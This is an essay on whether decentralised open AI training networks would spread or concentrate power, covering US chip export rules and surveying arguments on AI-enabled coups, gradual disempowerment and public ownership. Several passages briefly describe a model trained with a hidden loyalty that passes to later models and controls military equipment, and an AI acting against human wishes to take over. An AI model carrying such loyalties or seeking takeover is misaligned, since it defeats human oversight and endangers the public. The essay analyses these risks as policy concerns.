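American export rules had long restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use such chips over the internet in data centres elsewhere. BIS, the Commerce Department agency responsible for export controls, announced a rule in November 2026 to stop this (BIS 2026). Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries.

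Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A B200 doing 8-bit arithmetic has a total of 4,500 × 8, or 36,000, so about 333 B200s reach the threshold. The roughly 135 GPUs in an average round of Covenant-72B total 4.9 million, or 40% of the threshold.

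The total can also come from "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as a single system. A training network does something like this over the internet, so a bigger one might count if its nodes were in data centres and it provided computing power to a Chinese company. But the rule depends on what the exporter knows, and an exporter may not know that a buyer plans to join a network. Training a model for everyone also may not count as providing computing power to a particular company. The government is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how linked sites are added up to be important topics.

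The rule will affect contributors in some countries sooner, because it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except in certain transactions with American-owned buyers. Universities and start-ups there will find it harder to get the hardware for a training run like Covenant-72B's.

The same rule formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including export controls on the weights of some advanced models. Those controls did not cover published weights, but they could have affected much larger networks that train across borders, because such networks send their weights abroad before publishing them.

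The rule is meant to slow China's large laboratories, but it may affect open networks most through the Chinese open-weight models they use. If Chinese companies lose access to chips abroad and release fewer models as a result, the small projects that depend on those models will also slow down.

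## Would open networks spread power? The arguments from 2019 to 2026

Open networks have so far trained models too weak to shift much power. Whether stronger models would spread power depends on how AGI would concentrate it. The main accounts of how this would happen all start from the observation that powerful people have always needed many others to work for them, and that AGI might end that need.

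### When leaders need fewer people

Someone who wants to seize a country by force needs soldiers to obey orders and officials to keep the government running, and either group can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could remove this obstacle. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Someone inside an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model, and that model might pass the loyalty on to later models and end up running military equipment. Or a small group could keep the strongest models to itself and use them for planning, hacking and weapons design, while everyone who might resist has much weaker models.

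Open networks could help against exclusive access, because people with comparable models could defend their computers and work out what the plotters were doing. They would not help against an army of robots that obey only the president, because having an excellent model doesn't give citizens control of the robots. Open weights let outsiders search for hidden loyalties, but a network that accepts changes from strangers also gives attackers a new place to plant them. Davidson and colleagues would deal with exclusive access by letting several independent groups use the strongest models, which doesn't require anyone to publish the weights.

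In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control without anyone seizing it. People have some influence over governments and markets because they vote and buy things, but also because these systems depend on their work. A company that keeps its staff after a rival has switched to cheaper AI may go out of business, so competition pushes even reluctant managers to switch too. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated or content. Kulveit and colleagues think power could pass to the AI systems themselves rather than to a few rich people.

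An open network could change who owns the AI that replaces workers, and thousands of contributors might share the income. Workers would still have to compete with AI, because a collectively owned model can undercut a human translator as easily as OpenAI's can, and its owners would probably want it to. A market where AI agents buy from one another, as SingularityNET's founders planned, might even speed up the replacement of workers by letting money circulate with few people involved.

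In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare AGI to oil. A government funded by oil can neglect its citizens because, unlike one funded by taxes on their work, it doesn't need them to be productive. They argue that if AI did people's work, governments and companies would lose their reason to invest in people, and people would lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed.

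Many of the remedies in *The Intelligence Curse* are forms of decentralisation, including open-weight models, cheaper chips for people to own and training runs like Prime Intellect's. Suppose an AI system that could do most of a skilled job cost $20,000 a year. An employer would save money by replacing a worker with it, but few workers could afford their own. Competition from open models would push that price down. Open networks might therefore stop a few laboratories from collecting most of the income, but they can't make employers need people again.

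Drago and Laine accept this and hope mainly to gain time. While AI still works best alongside people, more people could acquire skills, savings and a share of the AI economy. In April 2025 they thought this period would last at least a few years, partly because AI seemed almost seven years away from reliably completing tasks that take a person a month. That estimate now looks far too long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) found that public models can complete tasks that take a person up to 27 hours with a 50% success rate, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would reach a working month of 167 hours in less than ten months. Drago and Laine used a stricter success rate of 80%, which would take longer to reach, but probably not years longer.

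*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions the assumption, behind gradual accounts such as Kulveit and colleagues', that AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose their influence. Voters losing their jobs could try to interrupt it while their votes still count. Nothing had interrupted it by the end of 2026, but on 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, US Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation for a permanent ban on superintelligence and repeated a call to pause advanced AI development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

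### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, thinks the balance between attack and defence matters more than how many people have AI. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that freedom survives more easily where defence is easy. Switzerland's mountains, for example, helped small communities govern themselves without a powerful ruler to protect them. He called his programme "d/acc", where "d" stands for defensive, decentralised or democratic, and "acc" for acceleration. It would speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them, such as clean indoor air, secure software and tools for checking whether a claim is true.

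Buterin also ran nine polls asking his Twitter followers whether they would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or controlled by a monopoly, varying who would hold the monopoly. A majority chose the delay in every poll. His followers are not typical of the public, but the result is interesting because many of them work in technology and might have been expected to oppose delay.

This is a good argument for some of what open networks do. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines to look for flaws in its software, without sending the code to a company that might leak it or cut off access. It is a weaker argument for giving everyone the most capable model, since attackers could use the same model to find flaws in the software of a hospital that had not checked.

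Buterin recognised that defence might not be ready in time. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested, as a first step, making people legally liable for harm done with AI. If that were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless they received fresh signatures every week from several international bodies. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so no signatory could switch off its rivals' machines while keeping its own running.

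A large network of home computers could undermine such a pause, because the controls would apply to industrial hardware. This is a minor problem at the networks' present size. A cluster like the one that trained Astra would still have about 1,000 GPUs after a 99% cut, roughly seven times as many as Covenant-72B used in an average round.

*The Intelligence Curse* builds on Buterin's idea and adds a political reason for it. Drago and Laine expect that governments would respond to an AI catastrophe by centralising control, and doubt that they would give it back. They conclude that people who want open AI should be especially keen to prevent disasters. They also argue that an AI acting against human wishes would find it harder to take over a world in which many others had capable AI. They admit that this argument holds only if the AI can't improve itself extremely fast.

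### Goertzel's networks and Sanders's public fund

Ben Goertzel and Bernie Sanders both object to a few companies controlling AI. Goertzel wants to build alternatives to the companies, while Sanders wants the public to own half of them.

In *The crusade against the oligopolies*, Goertzel takes his explanation of inequality from a book by Per Molander. Rich people can accept good bets that poor people can't afford to lose, so a small advantage grows. Suppose a $100 bet has an even chance of returning $300 or nothing. On average it gains $50, but someone who has only $100 faces a 50% chance of losing everything and being unable to bet again. Someone with $10,000 can keep betting and will almost certainly come out ahead. Goertzel thinks large technology companies have gained so much this way that competing with them directly is hopeless. He wants people to "make up new games", with new networks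 and new kinds of money, until decentralised networks matter more than the companies.

The weakness of this plan is that a few parties can come to dominate the new networks too. Goertzel himself complains that a few cryptocurrencies, controlled by a fairly small number of parties, have captured most of the cryptocurrency market. The concentration of stake in Bittensor suggests that AI networks have the same problem. Goertzel also writes that decentralisation is not "intrinsically a good thing", and that designs for crypto tokens rarely work out as expected. His case depends on networks that let people take part in decisions, and owning a crypto token doesn't guarantee that they can.

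In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that the public has a claim on AI because companies built it from people's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without asking or paying them. He therefore sees AI as a public resource like Norway's oil, which pays into a fund worth more than $2 trillion. Under his proposal, the largest AI companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in stock, and the government would get voting shares and equal representation on their boards.

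Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a $7 trillion AI sovereign wealth fund on 18 June 2026. Seven commissioners would vote the public's shares, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Companies would have to separate their AI business from any other businesses, such as advertising. Paying out 5% of the fund each year would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

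Funding the payments could weaken the fund's control of the companies. If the companies paid no dividends and the fund had to sell 5% of its shares every year to raise the money, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years, and its voting power would fall too. The founders' special share at Anthropic also carries a majority on most matters, so half of the ordinary stock would not be enough to outvote them. The bill would have to override such arrangements for Sanders's plan to work.

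Sam Altman of OpenAI asked to meet Sanders and told him he also wanted the public to own equity in AI companies, though not 50%, according to *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). President Trump also spoke warmly of a partnership with the public. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed the bill but admitted that the idea appealed even to conservatives, according to Ma (2026).

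The main difference between the two plans is who gets a say. Every American would have a stake in Sanders's fund without buying anything or understanding blockchains, and the commission could block decisions at the companies that already have the strongest models. But people in other countries, whose writing was also used to train those models, would get nothing. Goertzel's networks are open to people in any country, but voting usually requires holding crypto tokens, and the votes have no effect on OpenAI or Anthropic.

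Sanders's plan also depends on the American government behaving well. A president who gained influence over the commission would have a say in every leading laboratory at once. The confirmation process makes this harder, but Davidson and colleagues worry about heads of state as well as company executives.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Spreading power also spreads the ability to do harm. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball because they need rare materials and large facilities, but nobody knew that before studying the physics. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some metal, glass and an electric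 current.

His hypothesis is that technology will eventually reach a level at which devastation is almost certain unless the world changes in particular ways. At present, governments can't reliably stop individuals from secretly doing something terrible, and no global authority can reliably stop governments. People also have such varied motives that a few would cause mass destruction if they could.

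Some invented numbers illustrate why it matters how many people have access. Suppose one person in 10 million would use a certain ability for mass killing. If 1,000 people have the ability, the chance that any of them would do so is about 1 in 10,000. If a billion people have it, about 100 of them would. Buterin's approach is to stop those 100 from succeeding. Three independent layers of defence that each stopped 90% of attempts would let through one in a thousand, leaving about a 10% chance of a disaster. If a shared flaw made all three layers miss the same attempts, about ten would succeed.

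Bostrom considers how governments might prevent such attacks. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software watches for suspicious behaviour, and officers respond to what it detects. He uses the example to show what prevention could require and acknowledges the danger that such a system would be used for oppression. *The Intelligence Curse* treats the example as a warning about where fear of open technology can lead. Drago and Laine would instead screen orders for synthetic DNA, monitor wastewater for new diseases and use AI to rewrite insecure software.

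These answers work better for some dangers than others. Drago and Laine point out that making a pandemic also takes physical materials and laboratory skills, which gives defenders something to control besides the AI model. A cyberattack needs only a computer, so a model that could attack hospitals or power stations by itself would be much closer to a black ball. Bostrom's argument shows that a network should test what its model can do before publishing it, though not that AGI is a black ball. The people who trained Covenant-72B described no such tests.

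### Who owns the parts?

Another objection is that openness may not spread much power. David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West (2024), in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, accept that open AI has benefits because people can inspect it, reuse it and build on it. But they argue that someone who downloads a model still depends on a few companies for chips, cloud computing, training data and the tools for building models. Openness can therefore leave the industry's structure unchanged, and companies can use the word "open" to argue against regulation.

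Their example of a company benefiting from giving something away is PyTorch, a free set of programming tools that Meta created and most AI researchers use. Because these researchers build with the same tools as Meta, Meta can easily adopt their work and hire people who already know its systems. Nvidia also benefits, since much of this software works best on its chips.

The open networks' record mostly supports this argument. Every participant in Covenant-72B needed Nvidia's B200 chips, and SingularityNET's Omega agents need someone else's language model. *All Watched Over* (2026) predicts that this dependence will grow, because making AI more capable takes ever more computing power, data and electricity, which is pushing AI into larger data centres. The leading AI systems are getting larger and more expensive, unlike personal computers, which became smaller and cheaper over time.

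Widder and colleagues' argument is weaker on who can use an existing model. Someone who downloads Covenant-72B can change it and keep running it even if its developer objects. Renting a server from one of several cloud companies also leaves a user freer than renting a closed model from the only company that has it. Open weights shift power from model developers to users, but they leave chip owners about as powerful as before, or richer.

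### If the networks stay far behind

The networks are in this position now. An inferior model can still give people bargaining power, because it limits what a large laboratory can charge them. Suppose a leading model is worth $100,000 a year to a small business, and an open model would cost $5,000 a year to run. The business will pay the laboratory only if that leaves it at least as well off as using the open model. With invented figures, the highest price it would accept is:

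| Value of the open model to the business | Gain from using it | Highest price for the leading model |
|---|---|---|
| No open model | None | $100,000 |
| $10,000 | $5,000 | $95,000 |
| $60,000 | $55,000 | $45,000 |
| $100,000 | $95,000 | $5,000 |

However, a business's bargaining power depends only on the best open model available. Alibaba and DeepSeek already give away stronger models than any network has trained, so Covenant-72B adds almost nothing to that power. It would add more if the Chinese companies stopped releasing open models, although the networks' models might limit prices much less than the Chinese models do.

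A second-best model is much less useful in a conflict than in a market. If defenders use a model that finds 60% of the security flaws an attacker's model can find, the attacker can still choose from the other 40% and may need only one. A network far behind the leaders could therefore keep prices down for years without hindering the kind of coup Davidson and colleagues describe.

Such a network adds little risk of misuse while stronger models are free to download. But a network that is always three years behind the leaders will eventually publish a model as capable as Astra. By then they will have had three years to use their own models to fix software and prepare other defences. If they don't, the public bears the risk, especially people who rely on organisations with old computers and no security staff.

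### If the networks draw level

The gains would be much larger in this case. In the example, the business would pay no more than $5,000 for the leading model. Countries without a large laboratory could refuse the terms offered by a laboratory elsewhere, and no company would have exclusive access to the strongest AI. Workers would gain only as customers, because an employer could replace them with the network's model instead of OpenAI's.

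Some of the power would go to people inside the network. Whoever controlled its upgrades and validators would have influence over one of the world's most capable models, and the disputes at Bittensor show how hard it can be to find out who has that control. Chip owners would also gain, because a network could catch up with the large developers only by attracting far more hardware, and it would have to pay for most of it.

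Everyone would bear the risk of misuse, including people who had never used the network or agreed to its rules. If the network published its weights, Bostrom's worry would apply in full, because defenders would get no head start on attackers. Weights that nobody could extract, as Pluralis wants, would reduce this risk, but whoever decided which requests the model refused would then have much the same power as a company. A close race could also make the leading laboratories less careful, as the race model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests.

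A network that matched the leading developers and released its weights publicly would spread power the most, but it would also be the most dangerous kind. Whether the benefit would justify the danger depends mainly on how strong defences are at the time. This is a good reason to fund defences now, while the networks are far behind.

### If the leaders profit from the networks' work

The networks might instead help the companies they were meant to replace. Their methods for training over slow connections can also help a large company spread its own training runs over several sites. If a published method makes everyone's training 1.5 times as efficient, a company with 1,000 units of computing power gets the effect of 1,500, and a network with 1 unit gets the effect of 1.5. The ratio between them stays the same, but the company gains the equivalent of 500 units and the network gains half a unit.

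People who contribute free code gain very little bargaining power because they can't withhold what they have already published. Contributors are in a stronger position if they have something they can still withhold, such as data. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests that individuals and small businesses should keep control of their data and sell access to it on terms that don't permanently give away their advantage. A network of hospitals whose records no laboratory could find elsewhere might negotiate a good price, or insist on a say in how a model is used, as long as it hadn't published the records.

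A large laboratory bears more responsibility for misuse in this case, since it has a name, staff and money that a court can reach. The public still faces the danger, and faster progress leaves less time to prepare for it. The networks would have made the leaders stronger without gaining any influence over them. Widder and colleagues' argument fits this situation best of the three, and the situation could easily arise while the networks are still far behind.

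### Other ways to limit concentration

Open-weight releases from companies offer users most of what a model trained by an open network would, and sooner, because the companies have already paid for the training. They also carry the same risk of misuse. Their main disadvantage is that the supply depends on a few companies continuing to find releasing weights worthwhile. *All Watched Over* notes that the United States is falling behind on open weights, so much of the supply now depends on China.

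**Public ownership** could mean running AI models instead of owning shares in the companies that do. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders object that holding stock ties the public interest to corporate profit. For example, Senator Bernie Sanders wants both a commission that can slow AI down and a fund that pays everyone more as AI companies grow, so a vote to slow AI down could reduce every citizen's payment.

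Berkman Klein Center's *Bernie Sanders’ AI sovereign wealth fund plan is good* (2026) favours an "AI Public Option", in which federal or state governments develop and run models through public institutions under democratic control. Such a model would not have to be the best in the world. In the pricing example, an alternative worth $60,000 was enough to lower a leading model's price to $45,000. A public institution could also test its model and withdraw it from service, which a network that gives away weights can't do. But governments would have to keep paying for new versions, and citizens would need protection against government surveillance through the model.

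**A shared international project** would go further. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, 2023) proposes a single body with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Its member countries would share the benefits and enforce a ban on everyone else. This would end the race between laboratories and prevent a careless group from releasing a dangerous model, but people who objected to the body's decisions would have no other developer to turn to. Drago and Laine make the same complaint about other plans to centralise AI, and doubt that the people in charge would give up their power. Sharing control among rival governments would at least make the project harder for one leader to capture, but persuading those governments to join would be very difficult.

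**Outside checks on companies** are more modest and already exist in an early form. An evaluator with access to a laboratory's training records could look for hidden loyalties in its models, and could notice if a few executives were using a powerful model that nobody else knew about. Davidson and colleagues describe both dangers, and an open network can't do much about the second unless its own models are nearly as strong. Checks don't spread the income from AI or make people more necessary to the economy, so they don't address the concerns of Kulveit and colleagues or of Drago and Laine. They also depend on the companies' consent for now. Anthropic can end METR's access, and a leader planning a coup would have good reason to do so.
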